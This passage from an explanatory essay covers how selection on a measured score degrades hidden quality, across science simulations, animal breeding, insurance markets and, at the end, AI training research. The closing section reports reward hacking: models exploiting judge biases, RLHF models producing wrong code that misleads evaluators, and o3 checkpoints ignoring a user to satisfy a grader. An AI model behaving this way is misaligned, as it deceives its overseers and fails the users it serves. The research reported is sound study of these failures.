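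The new program reproduced four of the five sets of results, including the fall in effort, and in two of those four the final values were within 1% of the originals. It did not reproduce the results of the experiment in which laboratories' willingness to replicate could evolve. In the original, the replication rate rose slowly from 1% of studies to about 8%, but in the new version it climbed to nearly 100% after about 730,000 steps and then fell again.

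The cause was an error in the original code. Each laboratory inherited its own replication rate, but the program always used the starting rate to determine what the laboratory studied. The inherited rate therefore had no effect on a laboratory's success, and it rose slowly only because of how the program kept it between 0 and 1.

The corrected result makes sense. At an effort of 75, a study of a new hypothesis has a 12.5% chance of a publishable result, whereas a replication is certain to earn half a point, four times as much on average. So laboratories that replicate do well. But journals publish replications whether they succeed or fail, so care earns nothing extra and only slows the work down. Effort falls *because* laboratories are replicating. Once it is low enough, new hypotheses produce positive results so often that they become the better bet. (Leaving aside the penalties, the formulas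 put the switch at an effort of about 3.6.)

The main conclusion still holds, but part of the original explanation does not. A profession that rewards the number of checks can get worse even if it checks nearly everything it publishes.

### Lotteries, reviewers and rigour

In *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) tested three reforms that might work better than replication: publishing negative results, improving peer review, and changing how funders award grants.

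Their version of the simulation leaves out effort, so careful work is as quick as careless work. Each laboratory inherits a false-positive rate, starting at 5%. Quality still collapses when funders favour the laboratories with the most publications. So the collapse in this model doesn't require the trade-off between care and speed that was central to the previous section.

Publishing negative results helps only if journals publish nearly all of them. If $P$ is a laboratory's chance of a positive result and journals accept a share $p$ of negative ones, each study leads to a paper with probability

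$$P + p(1-P).$$

This rises with $P$ unless $p$ is 1. Even if journals accept nine negative results in ten, a laboratory that calls every hypothesis true publishes about 9% more than a careful one, and over enough generations that small advantage is enough for the practice to spread.

Better peer review has the same weakness, but it can make the published literature more reliable even when laboratories don't improve. Suppose every laboratory has deteriorated until it gets a positive result for every false hypothesis, while still detecting 80% of true ones. Without review, about 92% of published findings would be false. Reviewers who catch nine in ten false findings would cut that to 53%. Smaldino and colleagues found this pattern across many settings, and they worry that the improvement would disappear quickly if anything disrupted peer review.

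Awarding grants by pure lottery slowed the decline but was no better in the long run than rewarding publications. A lottery does not favour bad methods, but it does not counteract the pressure from hiring. Excluding laboratories whose false-positive rate exceeded a threshold worked well, even when the threshold was lax. With a limit of 30%, the share of false findings was often 60% lower than under a pure lottery. Giving even a fifth of grants to the most rigorous applicants also helped, though very large grants weakened both effects.

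In all the successful reforms, the funder can see each laboratory's false-positive rate, which is otherwise hidden. Smaldino and colleagues concede that rigour is notoriously hard to judge in practice, and that automatic measures of it might also be gamed.

### Fifty years of small samples

Real scientists do face pressure to publish. Evolutionary biologists hired by the French research agency CNRS in 2013 had an average of 22 publications, compared with 12.5 for those hired in 2005. For evidence about the quality of methods, which is harder to find, Smaldino and McElreath looked at statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists.

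They combined 25 older reviews of published research with 19 newer ones, covering papers in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies had a power of only 0.24 to detect a small effect, so they would miss it about three times in four. The psychologist Jacob Cohen had warned about low power in a widely cited 1962 paper, but power did not rise afterwards. The year explained about 0.1% of the variation in power between reviews.

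Both explanations of scientists' behavior predict this. Researchers might choose small samples strategically, expecting ten small studies to yield more papers than one large one, or they might sincerely believe small samples are adequate because they learned it from supervisors whose careers had flourished on them. The average across a whole field looks the same either way. Smaldino and McElreath think the reality is probably a mixture, but they say the evidence is insufficient to settle the question.

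They do offer a reason to take the sincere story seriously. Surveys find that many psychologists misunderstand statistical power, and the common misunderstandings tend to make positive results more likely, while mistakes that would damage a career are rarer. Selection would produce this pattern, but so would people's readiness to believe whatever suits them, so it is weak evidence that selection is the cause. Some scientists plainly do scheme. Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, cite focus groups at major research universities in which scientists described colleagues misreporting findings to mislead rivals and delaying reviews of competitors' papers.

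Records that followed individual laboratories would better distinguish selection from a change in behaviour. Under selection, each researcher's habits would stay the same, but those with small samples would train most of the students. A change in behaviour would mean that the same researchers cut their sample sizes when publishing began to matter more.

Whichever explanation is right, power in the reviews was low and stayed low, whereas the simulation predicts a decline. Power may already have reached its minimum by 1960, or other pressures, such as the respect of colleagues, may have kept it from falling further. The simulation also defines power more broadly than the reviews do. It includes everything a laboratory does to reach a positive result, including flexible analysis, and selection increases it. Sample size is closer to what the simulation calls effort. The reviews therefore show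 that bad methods persist under this kind of selection, but not that selection made them worse.

### Birds that share a cage

Animals provide a cleaner test because, unlike scientists, they cannot know what the breeder is measuring. A hen may compete with her neighbour for food, but not in order to influence the breeder's records.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports the best-known experiment. Hens in shared cages peck one another, sometimes fatally. Starting in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, Muir housed the daughters of each cockerel together and kept or rejected each family according to how it did as a group. Yearly mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Egg weight did not change, but eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, mostly because the hens lived about twice as long.

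Tiokhin and colleagues use the result to argue for rewarding groups of scientists instead of individuals. They explain that the most productive hens in a coop can be the ones that attack the others, so breeding from them lowers the total number of eggs. Muir's experiment did not test this explanation, though it may well be right. He bred no line from individually chosen hens, and his comparison line was unselected and lived one to a cage. He also measured survival. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996), a companion study of the birds' behaviour, describes the selected line as bred for both survival and egg production.

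*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, a study of rabbits, summarises an experiment in which breeders selected two lines of Japanese quail for body weight while restricting access to food. In one line, they chose birds by the estimated effect of their genes on their own weight. In the other, they also counted the effect on cage-mates. After 23 rounds of selection, the second line had gained about half a gram per round, while the first had gained nothing and its mortality had risen by 0.32 deaths per hatch.

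The score caused degradation in real animals because it left out the harm each bird did to the others. The estimates are rough, each only about twice its margin of error. The score itself did not improve. Sel ​ecting for a score should raise it if offspring match their parents, but these offspring grew up among worse neighbours than their parents had, which cancelled out the gain.

*Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) reports a later experiment in which two sets of birds were selected for weight using identical procedures. The only difference, according to the review *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, was that one set lived in cages with relatives and the other with birds assigned at random. Weight improved ten times as fast among the relatives as in the mixed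 cages, where it barely improved. Deaths were 6.6% among the relatives and 8.5% in the mixed cages.

A bird with a hereditary tendency to attack its cage-mates benefits from it when they are unrelated. When they are siblings, they are likely to share the tendency and attack it too, which lowers its own weight. Housing relatives together therefore made the score reflect some of the harm it had previously missed, even though no one measured aggression and the birds knew no more than before.

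Selection on individuals can fail even in plants, where behaviour plays no part. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, another review, describes an experiment with the small plant *Arabidopsis* in which selecting whole groups changed leaf area, the trait being scored, but selecting individual plants did not. This is probably because genes for larger leaves hold back neighbouring plants. There is no sign that individual selection left the plants worse than they began.

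### Heavier turkeys and more milk

Farmers have bred animals for meat and milk for decades, on a much larger scale than the simulations. *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) reviewed over 100 studies of the other traits that changed.

Breeders have their own version of Price's covariance. If they select for one trait, the expected change in another is

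$$CR_2 = i\,h_1h_2\,r_g\,\sigma_2.$$

Here $i$ is the intensity of selection, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities, and $\sigma_2$ is the standard deviation of the second trait. The genetic correlation, $r_g$, measures how far the two traits share genetic influences, and it alone determines whether the second trait rises or falls. Suppose growth in pigs has a heritability of 0.36, leg soundness has a heritability of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 2 points, and $i$ is 1. Selecting for growth then lowers soundness by 0.18 points per generation if $r_g$ is −0.3, and raises it by the same amount if $r_g$ is +0.3.

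Two traits may be correlated because one gene affects both or because the genes for each sit close together on a chromosome. Rauw and colleagues also favour the explanation that resources are limited, so an animal bred to put more of its food into growth has less left for fighting disease.

Some of the differences they report are large:

| Animals | Selected for | Problem | Selected line | Unselected line |
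|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkeys | Weight at 16 weeks | Deaths in an outbreak of erysipelas, a bacterial disease | 11.8% | 1.6% |
| Turkeys | Weight at 16 weeks | Deaths after exposure to Newcastle disease virus | 32.5% | 15.8% |
| Boars | Fast lean growth | Weak rear legs | 41.5% | 28.1% |
| Holstein cows | Milk | Days from calving to next conception | 217 | 74 |

Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. The Holstein figures come from only 20 cows. Another comparison found mortality at six weeks of 9.7% in a 1991 commercial meat chicken and 2.2% in a line preserved from 1957. The two did not descend from the same population, so selection may not account for the whole difference.

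Selection for weight also made male turkeys so heavy that they injured the hens when mating. In nature that would have limited their weight, since a male that cannot mate leaves no offspring. Breeders switched to artificial insemination, which removed one of the checks that might have kept the score in line with the animals' health, and carried on selecting for weight.

Meat chickens had the most striking problems. Breeders had selected them intensely, over many short generations, and almost entirely for body weight. Results were mixed for pigs and cows, which breeders had selected less intensely and for more traits. This fits the idea that selecting more intensely on a narrower score does more damage, though the species differ in many other ways.

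### When the other traits were fine

Rauw and colleagues reviewed undesirable side effects, so the studies they cite are a selected sample. They say that desirable side effects probably exist as well, and they report many studies that found no harm. Five generations of selecting pigs for faster or slower growth had no significant effect on the soundness of their front legs. In a 23-year experiment, 139 cows bred for milk had no more difficult births or retained placentas than 172 unselected cows. The cows in the table above took much longer to conceive, but they resumed ovulating about as soon as the others. In another dairy experiment, the trend in days to conception was the same in both lines.

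In laying hens, selection for early egg production had mixed effects on other traits. Poggenpoel, Ferreira and colleagues (1996), in *Response to long-term selection for egg production in laying hens*, followed a selected line of White Leghorns and an unselected line from 1962 to 1990. For the first ten generations, breeders selected almost exclusively for the number of eggs laid by 273 days of age. That number rose by about three eggs a year. The number laid after 273 days, which nobody was selecting for, also rose, by about 2.4 a year. The hens and their early eggs became lighter, while mortality did not change significantly.

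*Genetic response and metabolic adaptation to partial-record selection for egg production* describes a shorter experiment in Egypt, with 2,880 hens over four generations. One line was selected for egg number, another for egg weight, and a third was unselected. Mortality averaged under 5% per generation, with no significant difference between the lines. Four generations may be too few to reveal a slow decline, but the quail experiments suggest that conditions matter too. *Estimation of genetic parameters* (2004) compared hens' records from single cages, where a hen can't raise her own count at a neighbour's expense, with records from group cages. Both sets of records gave almost the same ranking of the hens' fathers, so selecting the best individuals should also improve laying in groups.

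The quail show that a real population can meet the conditions for blind degradation. A simulation can't show this, because a programmer writes in the link between the score and the hidden quality. The quail's genes happened to connect weight with harm to others, so selection for weight also produced harm. The laying hens show that another population may not meet the conditions. These experiments don't confirm Smaldino and McElreath's assumptions about how scientists learn and publish.

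Farm animals are an imperfect example of *hidden* quality, however, because breeders could see a lame boar or count the days until a cow conceived. They gave these traits little weight, but being able to observe them made the damage easier to repair. According to Dutch teaching material from Groen Kennisnet, problems with dairy cows' fertility became apparent around 2000, after which breeders gave much more weight to health and reproduction. But Van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021), in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare*, still found that selection for output often harmed livestock, especially on intensive farms.

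## What buyers and sellers know in market experiments and market data

Most sellers know something about what they are selling, so it is hard to tell how much of a buyer's loss comes from the seller's knowledge. One way to find out is to remove the seller and keep everything else the same.

Economists already had a suitable task, in which the player bids for a company. Thaler (1988) credits it to William Samuelson and Max Bazerman, who published it in 1985. The company is worth between 0 and 100 to its owners, with every value equally likely, and 50% more than that to the bidder. Only the owners know the value. Players often reason that the company is worth 50 to its owners on average, and therefore 75 to the bidder, so an offer of 65 should leave both sides better off.

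Suppose a player offers 60. Owners accept only if the company is worth 60 or less to them, so the companies she buys are worth an average of 30 to their owners and 45 to her, 15 less than she paid. As with Akerlof's used cars, the average purchase is worth only three-quarters of its price to her at any bid up to 100, so her best bid is zero.

Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, replaced the owners with cards numbered from 0 to 99. Participants saw all 100 cards on a screen before the computer turned them face down and shuffled them. Each participant made a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least as high as the number on the card, the participant paid the bid and received one and a half times the number. Otherwise nothing happened. The instructions did not mention a seller.

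People still bid too much. The average bid ranged from 29 to 39 across sessions, and only 8% to 40% of bids were zero. A bid of 36 loses 9, on average, whenever it succeeds. Bids were lower than the 50 to 75 that is typical when the task has a seller, so removing the seller may have reduced overbidding somewhat.

People might have bid above zero because bidding zero for half an hour is boring, so Charness and Levin ran other sessions with cards numbered from 20 to 119. The best bid in those sessions is 40, which earns an average of 5 per purchase. More than four-fifths of bids were above 40.

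Charness and Levin also checked whether people simply liked the gamble. In a version with only two kinds of card, worth 0 and 99, a bid of 99 always succeeds. It gains 49.5 half the time and loses 99 the other half, for an average loss of about 25. Depending on the session, between 41% and 70% of bids were above zero. But when they offered 86 other people the same kind of choice as a plain list of lotteries, 80% picked the best one. Most people could see that the gamble was bad once someone had spelled it out, but they had trouble working out, before bidding, what they could infer about the card from a successful bid.

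The cards involve only dependence, the weakest grade of knowing. Whether a purchase goes through depends on the card's value, but nobody knows that value or acts on an advantage. Even perfect reasoning by the buyer would not make trade possible, since she would bid zero and buy nothing of value.

But Charness and Levin wrote the rule to copy what an informed owner would do, so the experiment can't show how such a rule might arise without informed owners. The computer also reshuffles the same hundred cards each time, so although the buyer gets the bad part of the pool, the pool itself never gets worse.

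### A pool that gets worse

In another experiment, the pool does deteriorate. In *The Times They Are a-Changing*, Araujo, Wang and Wilson had 336 students play a game, mostly in groups of three. Each player holds a ball of unknown value, and a fourth ball is spare. About a quarter of the balls are worth 1, a quarter are worth 100, and the rest are spread evenly in between. In each round, a coin toss decides whether a player learns her ball's value, and by the third round everyone finds out. Once she learns it, she must either keep the ball or swap it for the spare. If she swaps, her old ball becomes the spare for the next player to move.

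The spare ball is worth 50.5 on average before anyone has looked. If one player has looked and gives up, for example, any ball worth 50 or less, the spare's expected value drops to about 32. A player who learns her ball's value late should therefore be more willing to keep a low-value one.

About a third of the students behaved like this. The other two-thirds used the same cut-off in every round, even after playing about twenty games. They adjusted it in response to bad swaps but failed to notice that these tended to come late. The results were similar when Araujo and colleagues turned the game into a decision problem for one person.

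The players who make the pool worse have the highest grade of knowledge, since they look at a ball's value and decide what to do with it. But each knows only about her own ball and gains nothing from another player's loss. Judging by their cut-offs, most did not understand that they were making the spare ball worse.

### Ten AI systems, some of them lemons

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to AI products in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* They recruited 330 people online and gave each 30 decisions about whether a patch of skin looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A good system was right 90% of the time, and a lemon 15% of the time. Every correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents.

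Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy label. All the good systems were labelled high-accuracy, but so were a third of the lemons, which had tested well but were unreliable in use because of poor data. A final group of 30 people, who chose among nine lemons and one good system, also saw the quality of each system's data, which revealed which ones were lemons.

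The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. From the systems' stated accuracies we can work out when it made sense to delegate:

| Lemons among the ten | Correct if chosen at random | Correct if chosen from those with a high label | Decisions that people delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% |

The last column combines people who saw accuracy labels with people who saw only names, because the labels had no clear effect on how often people delegated. Someone who was right 55% of the time should have delegated everything in the first row, nothing in the last, and in the middle row only if she had labels. How much people delegated changed in the right direction across the rows, but by far too little. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there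 were six or nine, and 30 rounds of feedback did little to correct these estimates.

The labels did help people choose *which* system to use. They added about 1.2 correct answers in every ten with three lemons and 0.8 with six. With nine lemons, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

Even people who could identify the one good system delegated only 58% of their decisions to an AI. Nothing relevant was hidden from them, so low use of a good product is not by itself evidence of a lemons problem. They may have trusted their own judgement too much or preferred to decide for themselves.

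No participant knew more about the systems than the experiment had disclosed, and nobody profited from a bad choice. As in the card task, not seeing quality was enough to make people lose money. But Erlei and colleagues fixed both the price and the number of lemons, and their experiment had no makers of good systems who could leave, so it doesn't test whether such a market would unravel.

### What insurance buyers believe

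Real customers sometimes know things that companies don't. Insurers' records can't show what a customer was thinking, but surveys can. Finkelstein and McGarry (2006), in *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information*, studied American long-term care insurance, which helps pay for nursing homes. In 1995, interviewers asked thousands of older people, averaging 78 years old, how likely they were to move into a nursing home within five years. The average answer was 18%, and 16% moved into one in that time.

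The answers were crude. Nearly half of the respondents put the chance at zero, and another 14% put it at fifty-fifty. Insurers' own formula, based on age, sex and health, predicted much better. But the answers contained some information that the formula did not. Among people with the same predicted risk under the formula, Finkelstein and McGarry found that those who put their chance of entering a nursing home ten percentage points higher were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to enter one. They were also one percentage point more likely to have the insurance, a noticeable difference when only 11% of people had it.

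These customers therefore knew something about their own risk, and probably used that knowledge when deciding whether to buy. The survey can't quite establish that they used it, because people who already have insurance may expect to use a nursing home more because they're covered. Finkelstein and McGarry doubt that this fully explains the link between insurance and expected use, since other research finds that people's use of nursing homes responds little to price.

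People with insurance were no more likely to enter a nursing home than people without it, even though the evidence so far looks like textbook adverse selection. Among healthy and wealthy people, the insured were less likely to enter one.

The explanation seems to be that some people buy the insurance because they expect to need care, and others because they are careful by nature. People who wore seat belts and kept up with preventive health care were more likely to have the insurance and less likely to enter a nursing home. The same was true of wealthier people. On average, the careful buyers' lower risk offset the higher risk of those who expected to need care.

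Strategic use of private information is not enough to make the pool of customers worse than the population. The market may still work badly, because both groups pay the same price although one costs more to insure. At least one group is therefore paying the wrong amount and probably buying the wrong quantity.

Adverse selection may be stronger among people who never become customers. Insurers turn down many applicants with visible signs of poor health instead of offering them a higher price. Hendren argues that private information explains these refusals in long-term care, disability and life insurance. If people in a high-risk group know enough about their own prospects, any price that covered the average member's claims might attract only the worst risks. Comparing customers by how much cover they bought would miss this, because a closed market has no customers.

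### The address that insurers ignored

Customers' private information cannot explain all adverse selection, because insurers sometimes ignore facts they already have. The British insurers described in the first section knew where their annuity customers lived but did not use addresses to set prices. In *Testing for Asymmetric Information Using "Unused Observables" in Insurance Markets*, Finkelstein and Poterba (2014) call this "asymmetrically used" information, to distinguish it from information that one side can't obtain.

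Their test looks for a trait $W$ that insurers leave out of the price. It uses two equations:

$$C_i = \beta X_i + \alpha W_i + \varepsilon_i$$

$$L_i = \gamma X_i + \delta W_i + \mu_i$$

$C_i$ is how much cover person $i$ buys, $L_i$ is the risk of a claim, and $X_i$ is everything that does affect the price. The last term in each equation is the unexplained part. If $W$ predicts both cover and risk, the market works as though buyers had private information. The test detects selection in either direction. Selection on the trait brings in more expensive customers if $\alpha$ and $\delta$ have the same sign, and cheaper ones if their signs differ.

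A working-paper version, *Testing for Adverse Selection with "Unused Observables"* (Finkelstein and Poterba, 2006, revised 2013), describes 52,824 customers who bought annuities from one large insurer between 1988 and 1998, at prices that depended only on age and sex. The customers who live longest cost an annuity seller the most.

Finkelstein and Poterba matched each address to census figures for the surrounding ward, an area of about 9,000 people. A typical 65-year-old man in an average ward had a 10.7% chance of dying within the five years they considered. In a ward where the share of educated residents was one standard deviation higher, he had a 9.7% chance. People in such wards also bought larger annuities, but only by about a fifth of one percent. Both differences were statistically significant.

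This can hurt an insurer even when nobody has a secret. Suppose two districts have equal numbers of pensioners, who live for another 15 years on average in one district and 20 in the other. If everyone buys the same amount, and we ignore interest, the insurer can pay out £5.71 a year for every £100. If people in the long-lived district buy twice as much because they have larger savings, the average pound has to last 18.3 years, and the insurer can afford only £5.45. Pensioners in the short-lived district then get a worse deal, even if nobody in either district has thought about life expectancy.

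Finkelstein and Poterba call this "passive" selection. In "active" selection, people buy more because they realize that they will probably live longer. The paper's data can't separate the two. Purchases were smaller in wards where more people reported a long-term illness. This seems to favour active selection, but illness and poverty are so closely linked that it is hard to be sure. Both kinds harm the market equally. Passive selection needs only a statistical link between how much people buy and how long they live, so it can occur even if no buyer has an informational advantage.

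Annuitants may live longer partly because an annuity encourages them to look after themselves, which would be a hidden action. This can't be the whole explanation, because better-off men in Britain were already living longer at ages when few could have had an annuity.

The annuity case is weaker than the lemons market because customers could not simply leave. The law required them to turn much of their retirement savings into annuities, although they could choose the size and type. The insurer's pool could therefore get more expensive without unravelling. Controlling for the characteristics of customers' wards also left much of the link between cover and long life unexplained, and some of what remained may well have been private knowledge.

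Insurers eventually ended the problem themselves by pricing on the postcodes already in their files. They could not have done so if only customers had known the relevant information. When firms proposed pricing by postcode in 2003, newspapers ran headlines such as "Postcode Prejudice". Legal and General went ahead in 2007, and most of the industry followed within a few years. By 2010, a 65-year-old man with £100,000 to spend on an annuity got about 4% less a year in London than in Glasgow. Finkelstein and Poterba suspect that fear of bad publicity and regulation had held insurers back, though they offer no proof.

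### When the better risks buy more

Annuities and life insurance make a useful comparison because a customer's long life raises an annuity seller's costs but lowers a life insurer's. Wealthy and cautious people tend to live longer, and they may well want more of both products. Their caution would then worsen the annuity seller's pool of customers and improve the life insurer's, even though they know and intend the same things in both markets.

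Studies of annuities find that buyers live longer than other people, but most of the life insurance studies that Finkelstein and Poterba review find no sign that buyers die sooner. One exception, which they credit to He (2009), looked only at potential new buyers and found that those who bought did die sooner. People who buy a policy because they expect to die soon may not live long enough to appear in an ordinary survey of policyholders, so private knowledge could be more common in life insurance than the earlier studies suggested.

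Buyers of Medigap, the private insurance that tops up America's public health cover for older people, were lower-risk than non-buyers. Most studies of car insurance found no link between cover and accidents, but one found that drivers with more cover had more accidents. The result depends on how the trait that drives purchases happens to vary with the cost of insuring the buyer.

### Losing on public news

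Someone can lose this way even when nobody knows more than anyone else. Thaler describes an experiment in which people bid for jars worth \$8 each. Their guesses of the value averaged only \$5.13, but the average winning bid was \$10.01, which is another case of the winner's curse. None of the bidders knew what a jar was worth, and nobody had set out to exploit the winner.

Koch and Penczynski report that Charness, Levin and Schmeidler (2014) observed the winner's curse even among bidders who all held the same public information. Part of the curse came from differences in how bidders estimated the value, and part from poor bidding.

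Speed can produce a similar loss in financial markets. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) models an exchange where trading firms see the same news at the same moment and are equally fast. One firm posts the prices at which it will buy and sell a share, and earns the small gap between them when ordinary investors trade, while the other firms wait for those prices to go out of date.

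Suppose the firm is offering shares at \$100.01 when public news raises their value to \$100.06. It tries to cancel the offer, and nine other firms try to accept it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, and all ten firms are equally quick, so luck decides whose message comes first. The posting firm cancels in time only one time in ten. Otherwise it sells for five cents less than the share is now worth, so it loses an average of 4.5 cents a share on each piece of news like this. To cover these losses, it has to widen the gap between its buying and selling prices, and ordinary investors pay for the wider gap.

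Everyone in this market knows the share's value, so private information plays no part, but strategic behavior is essential. The firm that posts a price loses money because rivals deliberately trade against out-of-date prices and the exchange's rules reward whoever gets there first. If the only customers were investors who arrived at times unrelated to the news, an out-of-date price would be as likely to help the firm as to hurt it.

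Budish, Cramton and Shim propose changing those rules. The exchange would collect orders and hold an auction at short, fixed intervals, perhaps several times a second, instead of handling orders continuously. The posting firm would then usually have time to withdraw its old offer before the next auction. If it did not, the firms that wanted the shares would have to outbid each other, pushing the price up towards \$100.06.

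## What training runs show about AI models

Finkelstein and McGarry learned what insurance customers knew by asking them. Asking an AI model what it knows about its evaluator is less informative, because training may have shaped its answer. But with a model, unlike a customer, researchers can save a copy at any stage of training, test it on qualities that the training score leaves out, and give two copies opposite beliefs to see whether they behave differently.

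### Picking the best of many answers

Human judgements are expensive to collect, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one, selected a language model's answers by a smaller model's scores, and then checked how the large model scored the selected answers.

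The experiments used two selection methods. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers to the same question, and the one the reward model scores highest is selected. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With both methods, true quality rose at first and then fell, even as the score used for selection kept rising.

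In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model stays fixed and writes the same answers whichever reward model is used to choose among them. It therefore cannot be adapting to the reward model, so selection alone must have made the curve turn downward.

The change in true quality under best-of-$n$ followed a simple formula:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

Here $d$ measures how much the chosen answers differ from the model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues arrived at the formula using choices among up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for choices among up to 60,000.

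Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to its starting level only at twice that distance. If choosing among 25 answers gave the best results, for example, it would take about 23,000 answers before the picked one was no better than a random one. Between those two points, quality falls as the score rises, but the picked answer is still better than a random one. The formula for reinforcement learning has $\log d$ in place of the second $d$, so quality returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

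Gao and colleagues blame the decline mainly on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Larger reward models and those trained on more comparisons did better. Making the language model five times as large made little difference. Quality peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between score and quality was almost the same. If the language models had been working out the reward model's weaknesses, the larger one should have been better at it. But the experiment compared only two sizes of language model, both weak by today's standards.

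According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), later researchers found the same rise and fall when they trained language models directly on preferences, with no separate reward model.

### Judges with a checklist

For tasks such as giving medical advice, where no answer key exists, developers now often use another language model as the judge. It checks each answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the judge's score for an answer $y$ into three parts:

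$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \epsilon.$$

The judge's score is the sum of real quality, the effect $B$ of the judge's biases, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, and noise $\epsilon$. Training uses only the total. If better answers are hard to produce and longer ones are easy, most of the later improvement in the score will come from $B$. Quality falls once the changes that raise $B$ harm it more than the remaining real improvements help it. This can happen without the model having any information about the judge's biases.

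In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical and science questions, using a cheap judge to grade the answers. Every 20 steps, they had both this judge and a stronger one, which cost 20 times as much and had no influence on training, grade the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's scores for the medical answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the cheap judge's scores climbed to 72%.

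They also tried a remedy. Criteria such as "well-organized" appear in many rubrics, so a model that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary can collect the same easy point each time. Yang and colleagues therefore removed a random selection of criteria from the score at each step, which makes any one trick pay less reliably. These are the results for their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters:

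| Training run | Score in training, late | Stronger judge's score, peak | Stronger judge's score, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 98.0% | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical, about half the criteria removed | 97.6% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 94.8% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half the criteria removed | 95.7% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

("Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.)

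The stronger judge makes mistakes too. Being too strict by the same amount throughout would not change the shape of its curve, so it cannot explain why one score fell while the other rose, but a bias that changed as the answers changed could. However, Yang and colleagues found that the answers had also become less varied and more like templates, which fits a real decline. That decline came after both scores had risen together early on, so the late answers may still be better than the ones the model gave before training.

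A much smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, lost 16 points on the science questions, compared with 17 for the larger model. So this sort of decline doesn't seem to require a highly capable model.

Exploiting a judge also doesn't require changing a model's parameters. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reviews examples from training, selection among outputs and prompting. In one example, from Wahi (2026), exploiting the judge raised the pass rate on 47 contract-analysis cases from 68.1% to 100%. The review advises against fitting a single law to such results because the studies use different tasks, evaluators and measures.

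### More convincing but no more correct

Human evaluators have biases too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model trains on a score that imitates human approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how this training affects evaluators' judgments. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs. People had three minutes per question or ten per program to judge whether the output was correct, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

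| Task and training score | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, score based on general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, score specific to the task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, score based on simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

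The outputs were hardly more correct after training. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become lazy.

In terms of correctness, this is divergence without degradation. But the incorrect programs also became harder to read, which a programmer maintaining them would call a loss of quality. Their logic became more tangled, and they had fewer of the small reusable parts that make code easy to check.

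The programs, at least, have a simpler explanation than the strategic behavior the paper's title suggests. A program earned the full training score if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, so one that worked only on easy cases earned as much as a correct one. Evaluators also tended to write only a few easy tests, so they approved such programs too. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but the evaluator recognized that it was wrong.

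Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models got better at the tasks, and their mistakes misled people far less often, so the flaw in the score seems to have caused the misleading outputs. The models trained on the flawed score might have represented their evaluators' weaknesses and planned to exploit them, but the results can be explained without assuming that they did.

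### Models that write about their graders

Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to plan against a reward model, but that is no longer a safe assumption for recent models. Many of them write out their reasoning before they act, and some of that reasoning is about the grader, the automated process that scores their work.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined copies of OpenAI's model o3 saved during a training run that was meant to raise its capabilities and included no safety training. In the paper's own tests, the copies' reasoning discussed the grader in 30–32% of cases, while their final actions were aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so some of those actions came without any written mention of it. In one hand-picked example, a user asked for an odd number, but the model decided to ignore the user because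 data attached to the request showed that the grader rewarded even ones.

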